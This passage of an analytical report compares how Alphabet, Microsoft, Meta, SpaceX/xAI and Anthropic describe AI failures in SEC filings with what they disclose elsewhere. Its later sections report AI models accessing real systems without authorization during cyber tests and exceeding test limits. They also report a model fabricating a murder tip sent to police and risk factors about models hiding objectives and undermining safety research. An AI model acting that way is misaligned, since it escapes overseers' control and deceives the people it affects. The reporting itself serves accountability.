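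Alphabet's AI risk factor is more guarded and describes harm only as a possibility. Alphabet writes that its AI products "may give rise to risks related to harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination" and other problems, which "could" lead to lawsuits or damage its reputation. Elsewhere in the same report, it acknowledges past harm. It writes that its brands "have been, and may in the future be, harmed" by product failures, among other things, and that "such incidents have occurred in the past", referring to security failures and disclosures of user data. Shareholders sued over user data, which may explain the franker wording, though companies often write this way about security.

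It is still not a promising target for a lawsuit, because the Gemini images were front-page news and the admission about product failures appears a few pages earlier in the same document.

Companies must also describe their material lawsuits, and their filings are much more exact about these. In its 10-Q of July 2026, Alphabet (2026) gave dates, courts and amounts for its main competition cases, including a Stockholm judgment of about $2.1 billion over shopping search results. It listed AI among many other subjects of claims against the company. The legal note does not mention a March 2026 lawsuit against Google in which a father alleged that Gemini had fed his son's delusions and encouraged his suicide.

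Meta's note is the most informative of the three. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), part of Meta's 10-Q for the first quarter, describes litigation at length, including suits by families, school districts and US states over harm to young users. It reports that some of these suits have "since expanded" to cover other matters, including "AI and AI chatbots", but does not identify those suits or describe what the chatbots did. The note covers the copyright cases over Meta's training data in detail, including a hearing on 25 February 2027. Those cases are its fullest AI disclosure, but they concern how Meta obtained its data rather than a failure of an AI system.

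| Failure | Who made it public | Closest wording in the filings |
|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Users, then journalists | Microsoft 10-K, July 2026: "instances" of "unintended consequences" |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | Users | Alphabet 10-K, February 2026: risks of "harmful content" and "discrimination" |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Reuters | Meta 10-Q, first quarter of 2026: "AI and AI chatbots", in a list of claims |
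| Copilot and confidential emails, early 2026 | Microsoft, in a notice to customers | The same general admission as for Bing |
| Suicide linked to Gemini, suit of March 2026 | The family | Alphabet 10-Q, July 2026: "AI", in a list of claims |
| Meta's internal agent, March 2026 | The Information | Nothing in the legal note |

### How the warnings have changed

Microsoft first gave investors a separate warning about AI in its 10-K of August 2018. It wrote that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that datasets "may be insufficient or contain biased information". It did not mention Tay, a Twitter chatbot it had withdrawn two years earlier after users got it to post racist abuse within a day of its launch. The core of the warning was the same in July 2026, after several notorious failures. Microsoft wrote then that its AI models and training methods "may be flawed" and that datasets "may be overbroad,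 insufficient, or contain biased or inaccurate information".

Alphabet's wording has changed just as little. In February 2019 the company warned that products using AI could raise "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges" that might hurt its brands and demand for its products. Its February 2026 10-K has the same sentence with "regulatory" added to the list. Alphabet has since written a separate AI risk factor, but its July 10-Q, which sets out every material change to the risk factors since the 10-K, does not change the earlier passage.

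Microsoft's text changed in one important way. In July 2023, in its first annual report after the Bing episode, Microsoft wrote only that "if" its AI had unintended consequences, it "may experience" harm to its reputation. Within the next three years, it replaced this conditional wording with "we have experienced". The 2026 text also refers to "our AI models", while the 2025 text, in Microsoft's *Risk Factors*, referred to AI algorithms in general. But the 2025 text named OpenAI as a developer of some of the AI that Microsoft sells, and the 2026 passage mentions only "third parties".

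The other additions follow new products. Microsoft now warns about agents that act autonomously and about companion systems that users may come to depend on. Lawsuits over companion chatbots at other companies may well have prompted the second warning, so failures probably influence what lawyers add. But the lawyers add only a category of risk and leave out the event that suggested it.

### What studies of the filings have found

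The three companies are typical in this respect. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% to 43%, with most of the increase after 2022. Only two of 385 randomly checked matches had nothing to do with AI, so the count is reliable, though it may miss companies that used other words.

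More than a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Some of them must have a real exposure to other people's AI, but this count doesn't show which companies were worried and which had lawyers who copied a paragraph from a competitor. Companies also wrote an average of only 2.7 sentences on AI risk in 2024.

The researchers read 444 of the sentences, taken from 50 companies. They chose 20 companies at random, 20 that had newly mentioned AI as a risk but not as part of their business, and the ten largest listed US technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Two people labeled each sentence independently. They agreed on between 82% and 95.5% of the labels, depending on the category, and resolved disagreements by discussion.

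The technology companies wrote the most, averaging 17 sentences on legal risks such as new regulation, 11 on competition, and 8 on risks to society, which included misuse, bias and system failures. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that these companies tended to attribute the social risks to third parties and rarely acknowledged their own part in them, and then usually in general or hypothetical terms. Meta, for instance, warned that it "may not have insight into, or control over" how others use its AI. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities or the risks of several AI systems interacting, though AI developers publish research on both.

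The study is less useful for judging candor because the researchers labeled sentences by type of risk without recording whether each one described something that had already happened. They also did not measure boilerplate systematically, so their finding that it is common rests on their reading of a small sample. Their data end with the reports for 2024, before Microsoft's admission of July 2026.

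Other research gives no reason to expect the problem to correct itself. Most of the earlier reports that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reviewed came from law firms, consultants and similar bodies, covered one or two years, and counted mentions of AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in October 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. Cybersecurity disclosure has a longer history. Companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures became more useful. In 2023 the SEC went further and required companies to report particular incidents.

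### The rule for cyberattacks

Microsoft was among the first large companies to use the new rule. On 12 January 2024 it discovered that hackers backed by the Russian state had been reading the emails of some of its senior executives and legal and security staff since November. It reported this to the SEC on 19 January under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the item for material cybersecurity incidents, and published a blog post the same day.

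Microsoft filed on the fourth business day after detecting the attack, sooner than the rule required. The four-day limit starts only when a company finds an incident material, and Microsoft wrote in the filing that it had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to affect its finances materially. On 8 March it amended the filing to add that the hackers had used what they stole to reach source code and internal systems.

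This is a good disclosure by the four tests of candor. Microsoft promptly described a particular attack that no one else had exposed. The first version was incomplete, but Microsoft corrected it within two months. The 10-K of July 2026 still explains that the hackers got in by trying common passwords on many accounts until one worked on an old test account. In the same filing, Microsoft admits that the incident has harmed its reputation and customer relationships.

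The AI risk factor, with its unnamed "instances", appears a few pages later in the same report. Because the company, form and year are the same, this is about as clean a comparison as public filings allow. The 8-K rule is a likely reason for the difference. Once Microsoft had described the attack in an 8-K, repeating the description every year revealed nothing new, and leaving it out would have looked odd. No AI failure had ever been described in an 8-K.

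There are other explanations. A foreign intelligence service reading executives' email is more serious than a chatbot's declaration of love. Companies also find it easier to admit that they were attacked than that they built a faulty product, which fits the finding that technology companies blame third parties for AI risks. And Microsoft had to warn customers whose correspondence the hackers had taken, so the news would have come out anyway.

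Item 1.05 would cover few AI failures. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that endangers the systems or the data in them. An accident can qualify, so the data exposure that an agent caused inside Meta fits the definition, and Meta would have had to report it if the company had judged it material. The Copilot error fits less well, because Microsoft said nobody saw anything they were not already entitled to see. A chatbot encouraging a suicide falls outside the definition.

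The SEC has shown little interest in a similar item on AI failures. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI and how AI affects their operations and customers. The committee did not propose that companies report individual incidents.

Companies also have a real objection to rules of this kind. In 2025 five banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, arguing that early disclosure can help attackers and confuse investors. A ransomware gang had already tried to exploit the rule in November 2023, when it reported a victim to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack. The objection applies to some AI failures, such as a newly discovered way to make a model ignore its safeguards. It is much weaker for failures that the developer has already fixed or that involve no attacker.

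### Whether AI failures are too small to report

The companies can reply that they leave AI failures out because the failures are immaterial, which is hard to dispute on the usual arithmetic. Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $35.8 billion for the quarter that ended in June 2026, so the accountants' 5% screen for materiality comes to about $1.8 billion for that quarter. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's October 10-Q lists $1.08 trillion of future commitments. In the legal note to Alphabet's July report, every fine or award for which the company gives a figure is at least €1.5 billion. No one is known to have won anything close to that from Google over a faulty AI answer.

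Direct costs can understate the effect of an AI error, as a case from February 2023 shows. Google had published an advertisement that included a false statement from Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. The error had cost Alphabet almost nothing directly, but the fall in market value was larger than the $60 billion the company had earned in 2022.

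The telescope error did not cause all of that fall. Microsoft had presented its new Bing the day before, and a Google event in Paris on the day of the fall had disappointed investors. They were probably worried that Google was about to lose its hold on search, and the error suggested that it might. That is still a judgment about materiality, much like the one in the cold-remedy case. An AI failure that costs little to fix can matter to investors if it changes their view of a product the company depends on.

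The episode is weaker evidence about disclosure. Anyone could see the mistake in the advertisement, so Alphabet had concealed nothing, and an 8-K would only have repeated what investors had read that morning. A fairer test would be a serious fault in a main product that the company knew about and the public did not. Such cases are rare in the public record because outsiders seldom learn of them.

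Alphabet has also grown since then. Its shares fell again after it missed Wall Street's expectations for revenue in October 2026, as ABC News' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) reported. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Google AI Spending Shock*, put the next day's fall at nearly 13%, or roughly half a trillion dollars. That implies a value beforehand of about

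$500 billion ÷ 0.13 ≈ $3.8 trillion,

of which $100 billion is about 2.6%. If Alphabet's shares ordinarily move by 2% a day, a fall of that size would hardly stand out, and shareholders would struggle to prove that a particular failure had caused it. The same loss in dollars that alarmed the market in 2023 could now pass for an unremarkable day.

Share prices are a poor guide to how much harm a failure does. Meta's shares hardly moved when Reuters published company rules that allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. The rules did not appear to threaten Meta's core business the way a chatbot's wrong fact about a telescope had threatened Google's.

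An AI failure that is immaterial when it occurs may become material later, through the courts. Alphabet warns in its 10-K that related security and privacy issues, each immaterial when it occurs, may turn out to be material "in the aggregate". The lawsuits against Meta over young users show how that can happen. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million in the first personal injury trial, with Meta responsible for 70%, or $4.2 million. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Neither sum is large for Meta, but it told investors that, across all the cases, some plaintiffs are seeking amounts up to the "high tens of billions of dollars". The litigation began in January 2022 with claims about social media, and claims about chatbots were added later. If the chatbot claims grow in the same way, Meta will have to describe them in detail, probably years after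 the conversations took place.

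## xAI before and after the SpaceX prospectus

xAI allows a rough comparison of an AI company's conduct before and after listing. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do not, because they had been listed for years when their chatbots began to fail in public. Elon Musk started xAI, which built the Grok chatbot, as a private company in 2023. He merged it with his social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it on 2 February 2026. SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May and listed on 12 June, after Grok's most notorious failures.

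### What xAI explained while it was private

In May 2025 Grok started answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about South African racial politics. About a day later xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed Grok's instructions without authorization. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

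Two months later, an update meant to correct what Musk called a "center-left bias" led Grok to post antisemitic propaganda and call itself "MechaHitler", as Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* recounts. Musk first said that Grok had been too eager to please and that users had manipulated it. Four days after the posts, xAI apologized and said that for 16 hours a faulty update had made Grok prone to echo the posts of X users, including extremist ones.

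These were fairly good disclosures. xAI was prompt and specific both times, and its July account corrected Musk's incomplete one. It could hardly have disclosed either failure before others noticed, because Grok was posting in public.

xAI explained much less about the next failure. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok edit photographs of women, and sometimes of minors, to show them in underwear or in degrading poses. One group of researchers estimated that there were about three million sexualized images, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). In January xAI announced that it had added measures to block requests for sexualized images of real people. It described the new safeguards but not why the old ones had let so many images through. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, which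 did not address pictures of minors in underwear.

The new measures were also only partly effective. Reuters found in February that Grok still made sexualized images of people even after users warned it that the subjects had not consented. NBC News found more such images in April, a month before the prospectus.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX included a paragraph in its risk factors on two Grok modes that loosen the chatbot's usual restraint, "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice. The company wrote that these modes carry "heightened risks", including misinformation and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It published this wording on 20 May and repeated it on 1 June in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

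It also disclosed that regulators and police in several countries were investigating allegations that people had used its AI to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualized images of children. It faced lawsuits over the same allegations. It warned that the investigations could bring sanctions, "including loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past".

With those last words, SpaceX avoided the kind of hypothetical warning that led to the suit over Google+. But it did not name the markets, so a reader cannot tell which of several restrictions it meant. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok in January over the images, and Brazil had banned X for a time in 2024 over an unrelated court order.

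The notes to the accounts are more exact and list three lawsuits over Grok's images. Women and girls identified only as Jane Doe filed two proposed class actions in California, on 23 January and 16 March 2026, and the city of Baltimore filed the third suit on 24 March. As with Alphabet and Meta, the most precise account of an AI failure appears in the description of the lawsuits that followed it.

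Even there, SpaceX describes only what the plaintiffs allege and never states that Grok made the images, although xAI had announced measures to stop Grok from making them. Elsewhere it writes that "third parties have in the past used" AI technologies for improper purposes, which fits the finding by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues that technology companies tend to attribute such harms to others. The two main risk factors on AI products do not mention the antisemitic posts or the South African episode. The closest they come is a remark that people have accused Grok of being susceptible to "data poisoning".

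SpaceX is much more direct about its rockets. In the same document, it admits to past mission failures, including some that destroyed a launch pad and lost customers' payloads. It adds that several test flights of its Starship rocket, "including the 12th", led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to declare a mishap. The FAA can ground a rocket until it is satisfied with the investigation. No US agency has that power over a chatbot, which may explain much of the difference, although rocket failures are also harder to describe as allegations.

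### What the $530 million covers

SpaceX had set aside $530 million for litigation losses as of 31 December 2025. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, WIRED, 2026) linked part of the money to complaints about Grok's sexualized images. The prospectus gives little support for this, because the sum covers every litigation loss across the group that SpaceX considered probable and could reasonably estimate, and the company did not divide it among cases.

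The first of the three image suits was filed more than three weeks after that balance sheet's date. SpaceX also wrote that it could not estimate possible losses in the cases it described "unless specified otherwise", and it specified no amount for the Grok suits. The $530 million therefore probably included little or nothing for them.

Two older disputes could account for more than half of it. In a patent case against Twitter, as X was then called, a jury awarded $105 million and the judge added $67 million in interest. The European Commission fined X €120 million, or about $140 million, for breaking its rules on online platforms. Together these come to

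$105 million + $67 million + $140 million = $312 million.

SpaceX is contesting both and has not disclosed how much it set aside for either.

### What was new to the public

| Subject | Public before 20 May 2026 | Added by the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualized images | Researchers' estimate of about three million; xAI's new restrictions | No number and no cause |
| Investigations | Inquiries in Canada, Britain, Brazil, California, France and Ireland | SpaceX's confirmation, with few details |
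| Lawsuits | Complaints in court files | A summary of the three main cases |
| Lost markets | Reuters report on an unpublished draft, 23 April | The same sentence, officially |
| "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes | The features themselves | SpaceX's view that they carry "heightened risks" |
| Money set aside for litigation | No figure | $530 million, not divided by case |

Most of the new information in the prospectus was financial or was SpaceX's own view of its risks. Almost everything buyers learned from it about how Grok had failed was already available in newspapers. The sentence about lost markets is a partial exception. Reuters published it first, but only because SpaceX's lawyers had written it for the SEC.

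SpaceX would have had trouble arguing that Grok's failures were too small to matter. Its AI segment, which includes X, brought in only $3.2 billion of the group's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, but SpaceX attributed $26.5 trillion of its estimated $28.5 trillion potential market, or 93%, to AI. An investor who believed that estimate would have wanted to know whether the company could control its main AI product, just as investors in the cold-remedy maker wanted to know whether its product was safe.

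### What critics found missing

The group Guidelight sent a letter asking for a full record of safety incidents. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for the offering to be delayed, but it went ahead.

Securities law does not require a record like the one Guidelight wanted. A company would have good reason not to volunteer it, since anyone planning to sue could use a list of every incident, including those that harmed nobody. But the prospectus gave buyers no other way to judge whether its account of incidents was complete. It told them about the image scandal, but not whether xAI had had similar, smaller incidents before or whether its staff had warned that the image tool was unsafe.

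SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, raised a different complaint in a letter to the SEC on 16 June. It objected that SpaceX had not disclosed that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March. SpaceX had also omitted a March post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), SOC argued that these events might require an impairment test, an accounting check on whether assets are still worth their recorded value. The SEC declined to comment on a specific company, and SpaceX did not immediately respond.

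The accounting complaint is weaker than it appears. SpaceX bought xAI at a reported value of $250 billion, but because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX recorded xAI's assets at their earlier book values. Goodwill, the item most exposed to an impairment test, was $11.7 billion for the whole group at the end of March. SOC also owned no SpaceX shares and wrote four days after the listing, too late to inform anyone who bought in the offering.

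Its point about the founders is stronger. SpaceX warned in general terms about "changes in personnel" and losing staff to competitors. The warning was accurate but didn't disclose that most of the founders of its AI business had just left. SpaceX could answer that Musk's post was public and therefore already part of the total mix of information. That may be a good legal defense, but a prospectus is supposed to give investors such information without making them search the chief executive's posts.

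### The first months as a listed company

SpaceX filed its first 10-Q on 4 August 2026. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) reports that the filing's legal section covered content moderation, privacy, patents and sexualized deepfakes made with Grok. The prospectus had already disclosed the deepfake suits and the main European and patent disputes, so by this account the 10-Q updated known disputes and did not reveal a new Grok failure. This is only one report, though, and SpaceX's next 10-Q or its 8-Ks could still reveal one.

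MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) reported that the amount set aside for litigation had fallen to $354 million. SpaceX may have paid some claims or lowered its estimates. Fortune (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $7.8 billion and a loss of $541 million, so the amount set aside was about 4.5% of the quarter's revenue. Litigation is therefore a noticeable cost for SpaceX, but the public still can't tell how much of it is due to Grok.

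Grok also changes faster than SpaceX files quarterly reports. On the August earnings call, Musk told investors that Grok 4.6 would probably arrive the following week and Grok 4.7 in three or four weeks (SpaceX, 2026). A fault could appear in one version and disappear in the next before any 10-Q was due. An AI failure does not in itself trigger an 8-K, so SpaceX could choose not to file anything about it.

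Even a clear improvement in disclosure would be hard to attribute to the listing, because the image scandal, the investigations, the first lawsuit, the merger and the draft prospectus all came within about four months. The lawsuits were not filed until 2026, so SpaceX could not have described them in 2025, and they would have been public even if xAI had stayed private. The merger also put a different company's lawyers in charge of what investors learn about Grok. A prospectus carries stricter liability than the reports that follow it, so the May 2026 filing is a poor guide to what SpaceX will disclose later.

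Only the figure for litigation losses clearly depends on the listing, because a private xAI would not have had to publish its accounts. Learning more about the listing's effect on disclosure would require a new failure similar to the antisemitic posts of July 2025, so that SpaceX's explanation could be compared with the one xAI gave within four days.

### Why SpaceX shareholders cannot sue together

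Alphabet paid for concealing the Google+ flaw mainly because its shareholders could sue as a group. SpaceX's bylaws, which bind everyone who buys its shares, forbid such group lawsuits.

Suppose SpaceX wrote in a 10-Q that Grok's image safeguards were working when executives knew they had failed. The share price falls when the truth comes out, and an investor wants to sue under Rule 10b-5. Under the bylaws, the case belongs in the Texas Business Court, a specialized state court. But the 1934 Act gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over such claims. If a court refuses for that reason to send the case to the Business Court, and no appeal remains, the investor must arbitrate privately under the expedited rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. If a court also rules that it cannot compel arbitration, the case goes to the federal court in Houston or, if that court lacks jurisdiction,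 to the state courts of the surrounding county.

The investor would have to sue alone and without a jury at every stage. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that most consumer contracts ban class actions only in arbitration, whereas SpaceX's ban seems to apply in any forum. SpaceX can still ask to combine cases.

SpaceX says the Business Court should hear even federal securities claims, with arbitration as the fallback, though many reports described the arrangement simply as mandatory arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that the drafters knew fraud claims under the 1934 Act would end up in arbitration, while claims over the prospectus, which state courts can hear, would stay in the Business Court.

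Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf. At SpaceX they need to hold 3% of the shares to do so. At the $1.75 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the listing, that is

0.03 × $1.75 trillion = $52.5 billion.

Very few investors other than Musk could meet that requirement without joining forces.

Until recently the SEC would probably have stopped an offering on these terms. In 2012 the investment firm Carlyle dropped an arbitration clause from its offering after the agency objected. On 17 September 2025 the SEC announced in a policy statement that it would no longer hold up a registration because of such a clause, as Intelligize's *SpaceX Goes Where No Issuer Has Gone Before* explains. SpaceX was the first major company to go public under the new policy.

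The SEC's argument is mainly legal. The Federal Arbitration Act tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise, and the SEC found no such exception in the securities statutes. The Supreme Court had already allowed brokers to require arbitration of their customers' securities claims. In 2013 it also upheld a contractual ban on class arbitration, even though proving an individual claim would cost more than the claim was worth. The SEC took no position on whether arbitration clauses are a good idea, and sees its job as making sure that companies disclose them.

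SpaceX similarly argues that the bylaws are lawful and that federal securities law applies in full, whichever forum hears the case. It also warns that companies with volatile share prices attract class actions, which are expensive and distract managers. People who think such suits mostly move money between shareholders, with a large cut for lawyers, will see little loss in giving them up. Investors were also free not to buy the shares, and SpaceX described the restrictions over several pages and conceded that the cost of a claim "could exceed the potential recovery".

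That concession is serious. In the Google+ case, damages were roughly $12 a share. An investor with 1,000 shares could have recovered at most $12,000, far less than the cost of the lawyers and expert witnesses needed to prove fraud. Only holders of a million shares or more would have had a claim worth pursuing alone. The duty not to mislead investors would still have existed, but most investors could not have afforded to enforce it.

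The SEC can bring its own cases, but it recovers much less than class actions do. Labaton's *SpaceX’s IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* puts 2024 recoveries at $3.7 billion from class settlements and $345 million from SEC enforcement. Labaton is a law firm that represents investors, so it has an interest in the comparison. An SEC case can also deter fraud without recovering much money.

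Arbitration would also leave less of a public record. The Alphabet suit produced a published opinion, while an arbitrator's decision is normally private and binds only the parties. If SpaceX misled investors about Grok, the public might never learn what the evidence showed.

SpaceX's bylaws rule out class actions and jury trials for its shareholders. The prospectus discloses this and also describes a recent case of that kind against Musk. On 20 March 2026, in a class action by investors who had sold their Twitter shares, a California jury found that he had violated Rule 10b-5 with two statements about his plan to buy the company. Musk has challenged the verdict.

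Courts may not uphold all of the restrictions. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter from investors who knew of no major US company that had gone public on such terms, so courts have rarely had to rule on them. The ban on class actions is probably most likely to hold in arbitration, where the Federal Arbitration Act supports it, and less likely to hold for prospectus claims in the Business Court. Lawyers quoted by Cohen Milstein, another firm that represents investors, also say SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. But the bylaws require each shareholder to obtain a final court ruling before demanding arbitration, which would slow those claims. The first investors to sue may spend years arguing about where their case belongs before a court or arbitrator examines what SpaceX told them about Grok.

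## Anthropic's prospectus compared with its own safety reports

Anthropic allows a closer comparison than xAI because it remained the same company while it prepared to list. In 2026 it described many of its problems both to investors, in a prospectus subject to strict liability under Section 11, and to the public, in safety reports that no securities rule requires. The safety reports are much more specific about what went wrong, although Anthropic told investors first about one safety question.

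### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is about 240,000 words long. Chakravorti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that risk factors make up 69,800 of those words, or about 30%.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes some of the starkest risk factors in the prospectus. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people within the company shared this concern. Increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic's Claude models write a large and growing share of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. If those models were misaligned, meaning they acted against their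 developer's intentions, they could undermine that research, weaken future models or end up "operating outside of our intended controls". The damage from a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover.

Most of these warnings are conditional, but Anthropic also admitted that its models had already become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It wrote that it might also become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

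Anthropic's prospectus was less direct about misuse than the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published six weeks earlier. The prospectus said that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with AI, in a sentence that does not mention Claude. The earlier report described criminals, suspected state-backed groups and spyware vendors trying to use Claude itself.

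### What the safety reports contain

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model's abilities and its behavior in tests. Its risk reports cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use. A trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 gave almost the same rating and set an expected interval of three to six months between reports.

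The next safety report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

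Anthropic also had one of its models, Mythos 5, check a draft against internal documents and messages, and it published the resulting criticisms. One was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Another was that Anthropic had fully redacted an especially informative incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A company's lawyers would probably not let a prospectus include criticism that it was too reassuring.

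Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents at length, had been skeptical of these reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he concluded that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. He praised the company on the assumption that it had not left out the worst ones without saying so.

### Three failures in both kinds of document

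The August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's human feedback platforms ran without the filters that stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Contractors use these platforms to rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had unfiltered access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, so no one was reviewing the conversations.

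Anthropic later had a model search every message people sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make Claude misbehave. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

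By the four tests of candor, this disclosure was specific and fairly complete, and no one else had exposed the gap. It was not prompt, because the report came about four months after the gap ended.

The second failure involved cybersecurity tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment gave them access by mistake. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September.

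Anthropic blamed the partner's mistake, but in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it also cited the models' "motivated reasoning" and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems with the models in earlier system cards.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of those runs when the August risk report came out ten days later, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, three days before the prospectus.

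The third failure began on 18 July, when a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was performing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages and came to a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It invented an eyewitness account and submitted it as a tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts that Anthropic discovered this in its logs on 28 September. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October. The tip had gone to spam and misled no detectives. Police nonetheless called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had taken 72 days to discover the tip and another 11 to disclose it.

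| Failure | Anthropic's voluntary account | Closest wording that Nolan quotes from the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor chats without biological filters | Dates, number of people and exchanges, cause, result of the search | Misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm" |
| Unauthorized access during tests | Four incidents, cause, how the first search missed one | Models "operating outside of our intended controls" |
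| False murder tip | Model, its instructions, text of the tip | Systems that "take harmful actions independently" |

Nolan quotes only a small part of the risk factors, so some of these incidents may appear elsewhere in the filing. But one quoted sentence looks like a hypothetical risk factor. Anthropic wrote that misaligned behavior in internal use "could" lead to models operating outside its controls, though it had already reported four cases in which models did something very similar during its tests. A shareholder would probably struggle to win a suit over that word, because Anthropic had published the incidents itself, which made them part of the total mix of information. A company that voluntarily reports a failure therefore has less legal need to name it in a prospectus.

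### The threshold that investors heard about first

The order was reversed when Anthropic decided that AI was speeding up the company's research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. The decision tests the same willingness to disclose, although it did not involve an AI failure. Anthropic rewrote the passage about it twice in fifteen days.

There are two ways to meet the policy's threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think it is close to achieving. The other is a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one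 it has observed.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | Early signs point to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might recognize an acceleration only after the fact |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had happened before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | The new model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
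| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by future models and its overall progress |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three filings. The last two entries in the table can both be true, since the system card is about one model and the amendment is about the direction of the company's research. But someone who read only the system card would have formed the opposite impression from someone who read the filing a day later. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

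The August wording was weaker than it needed to be. METR had access to the unredacted report and calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the acceleration was 1.97. That is indeed less than 2, but only just:

(2 − 1.97) × 365 days ≈ 11 days.

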